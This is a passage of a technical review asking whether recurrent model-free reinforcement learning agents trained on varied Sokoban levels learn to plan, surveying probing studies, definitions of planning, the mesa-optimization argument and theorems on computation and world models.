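# Do recurrent agents learn to plan when trained without a model on varied puzzles?

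## The question, the puzzle and the agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a game and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Some of the strongest agents look ahead before they act because their designers gave them a model, which predicts what each action would do, and a search procedure, which uses the model to try out courses of action. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind described an agent that had neither. They trained a fairly generic recurrent neural network on hundreds of thousands of levels of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, using only reward, and found that it behaved in several ways like a planning program.

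Can such an agent learn to look ahead, that is, to choose its present move by computing what later moves would lead to? It might instead have learned many rules of thumb that mostly lead to the same moves. And if it does look ahead, did the variety of its training levels cause this? An agent can memorize a few levels that it sees repeatedly, but not if almost every layout is new, so it is natural to suspect that variety pushes it towards lookahead. Testing this is harder than testing whether the agent looks ahead. The Sokoban networks whose internals researchers have since examined all trained on the same 900,000 levels, so finding a plan in one of them shows that plans can arise under varied training, but not that the variety caused them.

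### Learning with and without a model

A trained agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and usually a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow. Model-free methods learn these directly from experience. Model-based methods also learn, or are given, a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. They use this model to determine which actions are good.

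DeepMind's MuZero is the usual example of the second kind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions. The first turns the observations so far into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and a candidate action and predicts the reward and the next internal state, so running it repeatedly produces an imagined future. The third takes any internal state and returns a policy and a value. Before each real move, MuZero looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm its programmers built in to explore these imagined futures. Each simulation starts from the present position, follows promising actions down a growing tree, adds a new state, and uses that state's estimated value to update the estimates for the moves that led there. MuZero runs 800 simulations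 per search in board games and 50 in Atari video games, then picks an action with probability proportional to how often the search visited it.

Good play alone would not show that an agent without such a loop plans. When Schrittwieser and colleagues limited the trained MuZero to a single simulation on Atari games, so that its policy network alone chose the moves, it still performed well. They suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search during training. A network can therefore make moves that look far-sighted without looking ahead when it chooses them.

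Sokoban entered this literature through an agent that is partly model-based and partly model-free. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to predict the next game screen, ran it forward a few steps for each possible action, and let a neural network learn how to interpret the imagined sequences. They chose Sokoban because it forces human players to plan, and they expected artificial agents to benefit from internal simulation too. Their ordinary model-free agent solved under 60 per cent of levels after a billion steps, which seemed to support this expectation. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, report that many researchers similarly think model-based planning is necessary for careful reasoning and generalization in artificial agents.

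*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents by where their model comes from and how much of their search a programmer wrote. AlphaZero has the true rules of the game and a handcrafted search. Its successor, MuZero, replaces the rules with a learned model. The agent of Weber and colleagues has a learned model and a partly learned way of using it, and a later agent, Thinker, learns its entire search. The network of Guez and colleagues has no explicit model or search. Bush and colleagues list it only as a potential planning agent, because before their work it was unclear whether it planned.

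"Model-free" describes how an agent learns and which parts its designers supplied, not what the network contains after training. A general-purpose network could learn to predict the effects of actions simply because doing so earns reward, and it would then contain an implicit world model. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happened in the Sokoban agent. It reports that some of the agent's weights encode how each action changes a position, and describes this as part of a learned transition model. "Model-free planning" is therefore not a contradiction, and whether any agent does it is an empirical question.

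### Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled warehouse, one square at a time, and tries to get every box onto a target square. Moving into a box pushes it one square forward, unless a wall or another box blocks it, in which case nothing moves. The player cannot pull boxes, and any box may go on any target.

The game is hard because the player can't pull boxes. A box in a corner is stuck, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it out. A box against a long wall can only slide along that wall, which makes the puzzle unsolvable if no target lies there. Boxes can also block each other. *An exponential construction for Sokoban* (Potma, 2018) opens with a two-box puzzle of this sort, and the level below works on the same principle. Each # is a wall, @ is the player, each $ is a box and each full stop is a target.

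```
#######
#   ###
#@$.$.#
#######
```

The left-hand box stands next to the player, with a target just beyond it. Pushing the box right puts it on that target but makes the level unsolvable. The right-hand box still has to move one square to the right, and the player could push it that way only from the square that the first box now occupies. The first box cannot be moved out of the way, because the right-hand box blocks it on the right and fills the square from which the player would have to push it left, and the wall below prevents it from being pushed up or down. To solve the level, the player must walk around the left-hand box through the upper row, step down onto the empty target, push the right-hand box onto its target, walk back the same way and then push the left-hand box. This takes eleven moves, two of them pushes.

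The rewards make the trap attractive. In Weber and colleagues' scheme, the agent loses 0.1 for every step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off one, and gains 10 for finishing. They added the smaller rewards because random play almost never solves a level, so an agent rewarded only for finishing would have next to nothing to learn from. The penalty for pushing a box off a target stops the agent from collecting the same point repeatedly. In the small level, the fatal push earns 0.9 immediately, while the correct route earns nothing positive until its fifth move. Over the whole episode, the correct route totals 10.9, while the fatal push leads to a total of −11 because the agent keeps losing 0.1 per step until the 120-step limit.

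An agent could solve this level without looking ahead by following a rule such as "never push a box up against another box in a corridor". But levels contain many kinds of trap, and such rules have exceptions and conflict with each other, so the question is how well an agent using only such rules could do on levels it has never seen.

The papers give different penalties for each step. Guez and colleagues give 0.01, though they say they follow the earlier scheme, and so do Bush and colleagues. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, who retrained the agent for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), use 0.1. The difference matters for any behaviour that takes extra steps to gain time, since 120 steps lose the agent 12 points at 0.1 and 1.2 points at 0.01.

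In *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete*, a technical report of April 1997, Culberson showed how to build a Sokoban puzzle that imitates a computer with a finite memory tape and has a solution exactly when the computer halts and accepts its input. "Complete" means that Sokoban is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The theorem concerns puzzles of unlimited size, however, and the levels that these agents play are small. Four boxes and a player can stand on 64 squares in at most about 38 million ways. Taufeeque and colleagues solved such levels optimally with A*, a classical search algorithm, in a few seconds to 15 minutes each on one processor. A network that solves them is remarkable because it has a fixed, modest amount of computation per move and no search code.

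The levels are procedurally generated, which means an algorithm supplies so many layouts that remembering them is useless. The generator works backwards. In the version of Weber and colleagues, a random walk first carves corridors out of solid wall. The generator then places the targets and the player at random, puts a box on each target and plays in reverse, pulling the boxes away. It tries many sequences of pulls and scores each resulting position by multiplying the number of times the player switched boxes by the total distance the boxes moved. Each pull is a legal push when reversed, so every position has a solution, and the score favours solutions that move back and forth between boxes. Fewer than 0.7 per cent of 40 million levels generated this way repeated an earlier one.

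Guez and colleagues used the same procedure to generate Boxoban, a fixed collection of levels that nearly all later work on these agents uses. Every level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always wall, so the playable area is 8×8. The unfiltered set has 900,000 training levels and 100,000 test levels.

Guez and colleagues built the other, harder sets from levels that their own networks had failed to solve. For the medium set (450,000 training levels and 50,000 for testing), they trained a small network whose memory they wiped at every step. It solved about 95 per cent of ordinary levels, and they kept only new levels on which it failed ten times. For the hard set, they took 3,332 levels from a separate medium collection on which a larger network had failed ten times. Difficulty in Boxoban therefore means difficulty for networks of this family. Because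 the small network had no memory between moves, the medium levels are a good place to look for any benefit from computation that continues from one move to the next.

### The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM

A feedforward network computes its output from the current input alone. A recurrent network also keeps a hidden state, a set of numbers that it carries from step to step, and computes each new state from the old state and the new input. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a widely used recurrent network whose learned gates control how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much to output. In a convolutional LSTM, or ConvLSTM, the memory is laid out like an image. Each square of the Sokoban board has its own small set of numbers, and the network updates every square with the same small filter, which covers only that square and its immediate neighbours.

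Guez and colleagues built an agent that stacks D of these layers and runs the whole stack N times for every move. They named it the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) and write its size as DRC(D,N). Most of the research is on DRC(3,3).

At each environment step, meaning one move in the game, an encoder of convolutional layers first turns the picture of the board, x_t, into a grid i_t with 32 numbers, or channels, per square. The encoding goes to every layer of the stack. Each layer d holds a memory c and an output h. At tick n, one of the N internal passes, it computes three gates and a candidate for new content from the encoding, from its own output at the previous tick and from the output of the layer below at the present tick. Then it updates itself:

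```
c_d^n = forget × c_d^(n-1) + input × tanh(candidate)
h_d^n = output × tanh(c_d^n)
```

The multiplications act separately on every square and channel. If s stands for all the memories and outputs together and f for one pass through the stack, then the state after a whole environment step is

```
s_t = f( f( ... f(s_{t-1}, i_t) ..., i_t), i_t )
```

with f applied N times. The observation stays the same throughout these ticks and only the state changes. The layers have separate weights, but every tick reuses the same ones, so extra ticks add computation without adding parameters. And because s_t is the starting point for the next environment step, half-finished work can carry over from one move to the next.

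For DRC(3,3), this means nine layers of computation in sequence before each move. A filter that reaches only adjacent squares moves information one square per layer, so through the filters alone, information can travel at most nine squares in one environment step. A winding path can be longer than that. Guez and colleagues added several features that help, though they describe them as less essential. A top-down connection feeds the last layer's output back into the first layer at the next tick. In "pool-and-inject", each layer takes the average and maximum of each of its channels over the whole board, passes these through a learned linear map and sends the result to every square at the next tick, so some global information spreads across the board in one tick. An extra input channel with ones along the border marks the edge of the board.

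After the last tick, the network combines the output of the top layer with the encoding, flattens the result and passes it through a layer of 256 units. From there, a policy head gives the probability of each action and a value head estimates future reward.

Earlier designs built the structure of a planning algorithm, such as a search tree, into the network and left only the details to training. The DRC has no such structure, and Guez and colleagues say they rely only on "weak but common inductive biases". These biases are weaker than those of earlier designs, but they still suit Sokoban. A move in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares on a grid, and the DRC's ConvLSTM memory is also a grid, where each square is updated using the squares around it. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the DRC particularly well suited to learning to plan in such an environment.

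Training used IMPALA, a method of the actor-critic type. The policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic. After the agent takes action a_t and the training algorithm has an estimate g_t of the reward that followed, the policy's parameters move in the direction

```
(g_t − v_t) × gradient of log π(a_t)
```

where v_t is the value head's estimate and π(a_t) the probability that the policy gave to the action. If things went better than the critic expected, the action becomes more likely, and if worse, less likely. IMPALA lets many copies of the agent play at once, 200 of them in the original work, and corrects for the fact that these copies run slightly behind the version in training. Learning signals flow back through 20 environment steps, so training can reward the network for storing something in memory that pays off several moves later. Nothing in the objective scores a prediction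 of the next board. The value estimate is the only forecast that training corrects directly, and it is a single number.

Later papers studied networks that differ from the original. Guez and colleagues gave their agent 80×80-pixel images and trained it for up to two billion steps. The 2024 network of Taufeeque and colleagues receives one pixel per square and also trained for two billion steps. It has about 1.29 million parameters, well below the two million reported in the original paper, but Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed with the original team that some of the published counts were typographical errors. The network of Bush and colleagues receives an 8×8 board of symbols and trained for 250 million steps. All three are DRC(3,3) agents trained on the unfiltered levels.

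### Probes and interventions

To find out whether such a network looks ahead, researchers need to interpret its hidden state, a list of about 12,000 numbers for a DRC(3,3) on an 8×8 board and about 19,000 on a 10×10 board. A common tool is the linear probe. The researcher first picks something the network might represent. In Sokoban, a typical choice is whether a box will later leave a given square and, if so, in which direction. The correct answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researcher collects them by running the agent through many episodes. The researcher then trains a simple classifier to predict the answer from the activations at that square. For each class k, the classifier computes a score w_k · g, where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of learned weights, and it chooses the class with the highest score.

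The classifier, or probe, has to be simple. Sokoban is deterministic and a trained agent usually plays deterministically too, so the present state fixes all its future moves. A powerful enough probe could work out those moves even if the agent didn't plan. Bush and colleagues compare their smallest probes, which look at one square and have 160 parameters, with probes of the same kind that get only the raw board as input. If the hidden state gives much better predictions than the board does, the network has already done some of the computation needed to make them.

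A network may contain information that it never uses, so even a very accurate probe does not show that the information affects behaviour. To test this, researchers edit the activations and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues add the probe's own weights for a class to the activations at a square, g + w_k, which pushes the network towards representing, say, "a box will go down from here". Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) make the smallest change that raises the score of the chosen class to a set value and sets the scores of the rival directions to zero. In the small level above, one could write the losing order into the hidden state of an agent that normally solves the level, and see whether the agent follows it. Researchers can also edit a network's weights, or set parts of its memory to zero and count how many levels it then fails.

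### What counts as planning

Researchers have used at least three standards for saying that the DRC plans, and some of their disagreement comes from this.

Guez and colleagues took a behavioural view of planning. They thought the many definitions that require explicit deliberation with a model were too narrow, because these would exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. So they named three properties that an agent should show if it plans. It should generalize to new situations, since a planner can compute an answer for a position it has never met. It should learn from relatively little data, since the rules of a game are easier to learn than the value of every position. And it should do better with more time to think. This standard is useful because anyone can test it without looking inside the agent, but rules of thumb might also generalize. The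 example of the imitation network shows that Guez and colleagues knowingly accepted this consequence.

Bush and colleagues look for planning inside the agent. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and they count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. This keeps the core of the model-based definition but does not require an explicit model, because the agent may predict consequences by any means. The definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, so it excludes agents that use a model during training to improve their policy and then act without consulting it.

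In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as the sequence of the agent's future actions. Any agent that continues to act has a plan by this definition, so the important question is whether the network represents it. A network causally represents its plan if a simple model, such as a linear probe, can predict the future actions from the hidden state with sufficient accuracy, and if editing the hidden state changes the actions in the way the probe implies. To count as searching, the agent must also generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the DRC has a causally represented plan and, with low confidence, that it does not search. Bush and colleagues, who studied a similar network, think its behavior strongly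 resembles a search that runs from boxes and targets at the same time. Both groups can be right about much of what happens in the network, because Taufeeque and colleagues require the agent to compare the values of rival plans, while Bush and colleagues accept visible revision of a bad plan as a sign of evaluation.

An imaginary network facing the small level above shows how much the standards differ. Suppose that on the first tick it writes the sequence "right-hand box first, then left-hand box" into its hidden state. It does this by a fixed rule from training, "in a corridor, move the far box first", and never represents the losing order. A probe can read the sequence, and if a researcher overwrites it, the agent makes exactly the mistake the new sequence dictates. The network therefore causally represents its plan, but it does not search, because it only ever produces one candidate. Under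 the conditions of Bush and colleagues, it forms a plan and follows it but fails on evaluation, since nothing in it predicts where the plan would lead. It may generalize well to any level where the rule holds, as Guez and colleagues would want, but extra thinking time would not help, because the sequence is complete after one tick.

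## Theoretical arguments for and against a pressure towards lookahead

The imaginary network above needed one rule for one kind of corridor. An agent that faces hundreds of thousands of levels would need a great many rules, and at some point it may be easier for training to produce a procedure that works out each solution when the level appears. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) develops this intuition into an argument. It calls a system an optimizer if the system internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta"), because it sits one level below the training algorithm, which is also an optimizer. Whether the DRC is a mesa-optimizer depends on what its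 weights compute, but the argument is about when to expect any trained network to become one. Since search is a kind of lookahead, a pressure towards search would also be a pressure towards lookahead.

### From varied environments to search

Hubinger and colleagues assume that reliably good performance takes some minimum total amount of optimization. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so narrowing a thousand policies down to one takes about ten bits. The training algorithm can do this optimization in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can do it while running by choosing among possible actions for its current situation.

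The next premise is that varied environments make the work done in advance expensive. Tuned responses have to cover every situation the agent might meet, whereas a search only has to find a good action for the present one. Hubinger and colleagues express this in a toy model. An environment has N different instances, such as levels, and the training algorithm has P bits of optimization to spend. Building a network that can itself apply x bits of optimization in each instance uses up f(x) of them. The training algorithm spreads the rest evenly over the instances, so the total for each instance is

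```
(P − f(x)) / N + x
```

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total as large as possible.

Suppose P is a million bits and each bit of search takes a thousand bits to build, so that f(x) = 1000x. With 100 instances, adding a bit of search means each instance loses ten bits of tuning and gains one bit from search, so the best x is zero. With 10,000 instances, each loses only a tenth of a bit for the same gain, so the whole budget should go into search. In general, adding search helps as long as the next bit of it takes fewer than N bits to build, where N is the number of instances.

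The last premise is that training algorithms tend to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a short description of complicated behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long maze. Listing the turns of a path with 10,000 two-way junctions takes 10,000 bits, but a program that solves any maze fits in a few hundred characters, or a few thousand bits, however long the maze is. So if training favours simple solutions that work across varied environments, it should favour search.

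The premises about variety and length lead to different predictions, though. In the toy model, search has an advantage only when N is large. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that if the maze is long enough, search is the shorter solution even when training contains no other maze. An agent that learned to look ahead from a handful of very hard levels would therefore fit the argument from length and be evidence against variety as the cause.

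Hubinger and colleagues say that the toy model makes many questionable assumptions and offer it only as a sketch. For example, it assumes that every instance needs a completely distinct policy, and that building a search procedure takes the same effort however many instances there are. They also doubt that it describes many networks of 2019. Developers used far more computation to train those networks than to run them, which favours doing the work in advance, so the networks probably learned a collection of well-tuned heuristics. Heuristics are enough for some games, such as tic-tac-toe, which can be played perfectly with a few simple rules. But they think an agent trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

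### Conditions that help or hinder

The pressure towards search also depends on the network and the training algorithm. A network with a memory can store intermediate results and spread a long computation over several steps, which is why Hubinger and colleagues think recurrent networks are more likely to become mesa-optimizers. Greater capacity adds to the pressure by widening the range of algorithms that training could find, and sharing weights between parts of the network adds to it by favouring simple solutions. The DRC has both a memory and shared weights.

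Penalties on computation time discourage lookahead, because applying a rule learned during training is faster than searching. Hubinger and colleagues speculatively conjecture that, for any problem, neither the shallowest nor the smallest Boolean circuit that solves it can be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is made of logic gates with no loops, so it needs extra gates each time a search repeats a step.

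The DRC incurs no time penalty for the N ticks it runs before each move, but it cannot run more than N. It can gain more ticks by delaying a useful move, but the game penalizes every extra step.

Building search into an agent weakens the pressure to learn lookahead, because it leaves less for the network to learn. Restricting an agent to a narrow task should also weaken this pressure.

Training might also be unable to produce lookahead at all. Gradient descent makes many small changes, each of which has to improve the network at least roughly, and a search procedure may need most of its parts before any of them helps. For example, predicting the results of pushes and comparing those results are of little use without each other. If networks with a partial search procedure play no better than networks without one, gradient descent may never build a complete one. Hubinger and colleagues call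 this problem reachability. They leave it out of their toy model by assuming that training finds the best x.

### What counting the levels shows

Sokoban is a good test of how far the argument from variety goes. Leave all 64 inner squares open, and put the four boxes, the four targets and the player on different squares. There are 635,376 ways to place the boxes, 487,635 ways to place the targets on the other 60 squares, and 56 squares left for the player:

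```
635,376 × 487,635 × 56 ≈ 1.7 × 10^13
```

The training set has 900,000 levels, or one for every 19 million of these arrangements. Real levels contain walls, which leave less room for the boxes but add an enormous number of layouts. A single layout with half its squares walled off still allows about 18 billion arrangements. An agent that trains for two billion steps sees at most two billion positions, so a table of those positions would almost never contain one the agent meets in a new level.

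Even the solutions to the training levels would be hard to store. If each solution took 40 moves, at two bits per move, 900,000 of them would come to 72 million bits uncompressed. Taufeeque and colleagues' network has 1.29 million parameters, which can hold at most 41 million bits, assuming 32 bits each.

Memorization therefore can't explain success on new levels, but heuristics still can, because the same heuristics apply to many levels. For example, if we record only whether each square in the 3×3 patch around a given square holds a wall, a box or neither, there are 3^9 = 19,683 possible patches. The starting positions of the training levels contain 57.6 million patches, or about 2,900 examples of each kind on average. Some kinds are much rarer than others or never occur, but a network that applies the same filters to every square still has plenty of data to learn which local patterns are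 dangerous. A few thousand rules about such patterns are also a far shorter description than a table of levels.

So having too many levels to store doesn't imply that an agent must search, because shared heuristics also compress and generalize. They break the toy model's assumption that each instance needs its own policy. If 900,000 levels draw on K shared rules, the training algorithm divides its effort by something closer to K than to 900,000, and K may be small enough for tuning to work better than search. The pressure towards search comes from the cases the shared rules miss, such as a push that looks harmless nearby but closes a route on the other side of the board. We can't tell how common such cases are from the number of levels.

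### Problems that need computation time

Quick rules may inevitably fail on some problems, however well training tunes them. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues proved two theorems of this kind in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They treat a policy as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It reads the state as a string of n binary digits and outputs 0 or 1, the two available actions. A policy has time bound t if it always answers within t(n) steps. They also assume a fixed limit on the length of a policy's program.

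The Policy Hierarchy Theorem compares two time bounds, t and g, where g grows more slowly than t/log t. According to the theorem, there is a task whose optimal policy takes time at most proportional to t, while every policy limited to time g does worse by an arbitrarily large margin.

In the task that the proof constructs, every state consists of the code of some program followed by padding. A slower program, D, runs the coded program on this same state for a limited time and then gives the opposite answer. The agent earns 0 if its answer matches D's and −R if it doesn't. For any fast policy, some states contain the policy's own code with enough padding to give D time to finish running it. On those states, D's answer is the opposite of the policy's, so the policy loses R, which can be any size.

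This result is weaker than it first seems. The large margin comes from the size of R, and the fast policy may almost never make a mistake. The proof guarantees errors only on states that contain the policy's own code. If programs can have up to K bits, such a state appears with probability 1/(2^(K+1) − 2), which for K = 100 is less than one in 10^30. The extra computation is useful, but it isn't lookahead, because every episode ends after a single action and there are no later decisions to consider.

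The theorem on long-horizon generalization uses the same construction in a task with many steps. Each correct answer removes one digit of padding, and the agent receives R once all the padding is gone. A wrong answer ends the episode with no reward. Training uses only short strings. Because there are finitely many of them, a fast policy can look up every answer in a table in constant time and match the optimal policy on every training task. But this policy gives a wrong answer and earns nothing on infinitely many longer strings.

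Ghugare and colleagues take this to mean that a network with too little computation to represent the right algorithm will learn heuristics that fit its training tasks and fail on longer ones. That may well be true, but the failure in the proof comes from a memorized table, the one strategy the counting example rules out for Sokoban. Shared heuristics might generalize further than a table, and the theorem doesn't establish how far.

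The two proofs establish that such tasks exist. They involve no training algorithm, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning would find the slow, correct policy even if the network had time to run it. They also don't show that Sokoban is one of these tasks. The theorems concern strings of unlimited length, while a board with 64 inner squares has a finite number of positions, so in principle a table could list a move for each one. Culberson's proof that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete offers some support for counting Sokoban among these tasks if boards can grow without limit. If some problems in PSPACE have no polynomial-time solution, as most complexity theorists believe, then no polynomial-time set of rules solves every Sokoban puzzle. Randomly generated levels might still include few of the hard puzzles.

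Ghugare and colleagues use Turing machines, but add that Boolean circuits would resemble modern neural networks more closely. Their experiments with recurrent networks address the question more directly, but belong with other experiments on training.

### Thinking as an action

Even if extra computation would help an agent, training might not produce an agent that uses it. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) ask when model-free learning leads an agent to stop and think. They extend the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which a discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards worth less. Their "thought MDP" adds a thought state to the agent. At each step, the agent takes either an ordinary action or a thought action, which changes the thought state but not the environment and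 gives no reward.

An optimal policy never takes a thought action if, as Hanna and Corrado assume, rewards are never negative and some positive reward is always within reach. Suppose a policy thought for k steps in some state before acting. All the reward that followed would arrive k steps late and be worth only γ^k times as much. A policy that took the same action immediately would get the full amount, so the thinking policy can't be optimal. With γ = 0.9, two thoughts reduce the value of that reward by 19 per cent. If rewards could be negative, an agent might think just to put off a loss.

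The proof also assumes that the policy can store the right action for every state, which real networks can't do. A network without room to store the right action for each of 10^13 arrangements can't skip straight to the action it would have chosen after thinking. Hanna and Corrado suggest that limited capacity may make thinking more useful, but leave this for future work.

Why would an agent ever learn to think, then? Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, an idealized form of reinforcement learning in which the agent repeatedly works out the value of its current policy and then switches to whichever action looks best. Write v(s, τ) for the value of being in state s with thought state τ. A thought action that leads to thought state τ′ replaces an ordinary action only if

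```
γ v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ)
```

The agent must therefore already behave better in τ′ than in τ, by enough to make up for the delay. With γ = 0.9, it must do more than 11 per cent better. Whether thinking emerges thus depends on the initial policy.

Their example is a row of ten squares with a goal at the right-hand end. The agent has two thought states. Under its initial policy, it walks away from the goal in the first and towards it in the second. After one round of policy iteration, an agent in the first state has learned to switch to the second and then walk to the goal. After four rounds, it no longer switches when close to the goal. After ten, it walks right from every square without thinking, so thinking was a temporary way to reach a skill the agent already had.

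Language models seem to start with many such skills. Hanna and Corrado asked several of them to add five four-digit numbers, either immediately or with the partial sums already in the prompt. Qwen2.5-14B was right 0.9 per cent of the time when it answered immediately and 95.2 per cent of the time with the partial sums. This meets the theory's condition, because the same model does much better from a different thought state.

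Hanna and Corrado suspect that pretraining on many tasks supplies these skills, and they tested the idea outside language, on a 5×5 grid. They first trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate an agent that output "A" before walking to the lower right corner and "B" before walking to the upper left. They then rewarded the network for visiting the two corners in that order. It learned to output "A", walk to the first corner, output "B" and walk to the second. When they blocked the letters, the pretrained network learned much more slowly. Networks without pretraining failed to learn the task whether or not they could output the letters.

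By this account, a DRC that starts from random weights and plays a single game seems unlikely to learn to think. But Hanna and Corrado distinguish their question from the one Guez and colleagues asked. In a thought MDP, thinking is an action that the policy selects, whereas in the DRC it would be part of the computation that produces each action. The DRC's ticks happen whether or not they help, and they don't delay any reward, so the proof that an optimal policy never thinks doesn't apply to them. The proof is more relevant to an agent that makes pointless moves to gain time.

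Ghugare and colleagues reply that the value of extra computation doesn't depend on pretraining or on learning many tasks, since the Policy Hierarchy Theorem requires neither. This is correct, but it contradicts little of what Hanna and Corrado proved. Hanna and Corrado ask when learning will select thought actions, and their model puts no limit on what a policy can work out in a single step. Ghugare and colleagues compare the best policies available under different time limits and don't ask how an agent would learn them. It is also debatable whether their example lacks variety. Formally it is a single task, but its starting states contain every program up to a certain length, and the right answer depends on what each program does. Sokoban is similarly a single task with many levels.

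### Models of the world

Another line of theory concerns whether a capable agent must at least contain knowledge of how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals, its policy alone determines an approximate model of the environment.

In this argument, the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state, acts deterministically, and receives a goal as part of its input. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent must be competent at every goal up to some maximum depth, meaning its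 chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have.

To extract the model, an experimenter gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose the experimenter wants to know the probability P that action a leads from state s to state s′. The goal is to go to s and take action a 100 times, and to end up with either at most r transitions to s′ or more than r. The agent's first action shows which of these it is going for. If P is 0.7, around 70 of the attempts will succeed, so a perfect agent goes for "more than r" as long as r is below 70 and for "at most r" from then on. The value of r at which its choice changes reveals P. For an imperfect agent, the error in the estimate is no larger than

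```
square root of [ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]
```

With P = 0.5, a maximum depth of 101 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.075. The error shrinks as the agent masters deeper goals. The proof uses only a small family of either-or goals like this one.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that broke their assumptions. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered a model with a low average error as long as the agent did well on average at deep goals.

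The theorem does not apply to myopic agents, which pursue only the immediate result of their next action. To reach s′ in one move, such an agent must pick the action most likely to lead there, but it does not need to know how likely that is. Richens and colleagues proved that one cannot derive useful bounds on the transition probabilities even from an optimal myopic policy.

An agent can have a model in this sense without using it to look ahead, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem doesn't show what the model is used for. For example, an agent could choose its actions from a table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. It would meet the competence requirement, so an experimenter could extract a model from it. But the agent would act by looking up entries without predicting anything, and only the extraction procedure would turn those entries into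 predictions.

Applying the theorem to Sokoban agents raises further problems. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so the agent can never return to many states. Each level has its own targets, but the DRC's task is always to fill them, so it can't be given the task of making a certain transition at most r times. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that Richens and colleagues' theorem and several related ones all rely on comparing what the agent does on different known tasks to recover the model.

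An agent with one fixed reward reveals much less about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an observer who starts with no knowledge of the environment and then learns which policy is optimal. For a broad class of rewards, the observer gains exactly log m bits per state, where m is the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits in total, while a complete model needs 1,900 independent probabilities. The result covers only optimal policies.

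Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal. They consider agents that act deterministically on the current state alone and are not quite optimal. They proved that, for any failure rate below 1, such an agent exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Poor performance in one part of the environment can invalidate the guarantee for the whole environment, even if the agent rarely needs to go there. They instead certify one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition.

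This objection doesn't apply to every agent Richens and colleagues considered, since they allow policies to use the whole history, as a recurrent network can. The alternative is also limited, because issuing a certificate requires knowing the true transition probability. It can confirm that an agent's behaviour fits that probability, but it can't certify an estimate of an unknown one.

Other papers weaken the assumptions instead. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) shows that competence at goals with just two different sub-goals is enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average and allows partly random policies. Nayebi also proved that if agents that see only part of the state do well at certain prediction tasks, their memory must distinguish between histories that lead to different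 futures.

Nayebi notes that no theorem of this type can prove that an agent must distinguish between internal states that its goals never test. This matters for Sokoban because the training levels differ in layout, but the rules of movement and the task stay the same. The levels do test whether the agent can tell a push that makes the puzzle unsolvable from a harmless one. A network could pass that test by predicting where each push leads, or by recognizing enough dangerous patterns.

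## Experiments that vary the training levels and the network

If varied levels lead a network to learn lookahead, the same network should learn something different from 1,000 levels than from 900,000. Guez and colleagues tested part of this prediction by training DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1), which runs a single layer once per move, on all 900,000 unfiltered Sokoban levels or on subsets of 10,000 or 1,000. They compared how many training and new levels each agent solved. They did not examine the agents' hidden states, so the experiment shows how variety affects generalization but not whether lookahead causes that effect.

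### Fewer training levels

With fewer levels, the agent repeats each one more often. Episodes last at most 120 steps, so a billion steps contain at least 8.3 million episodes. On average, the agent attempts each level at least nine times if there are 900,000 levels, and more than 8,000 times if there are 1,000. It could therefore memorize each solution with 1,000 levels, but hardly with 900,000.

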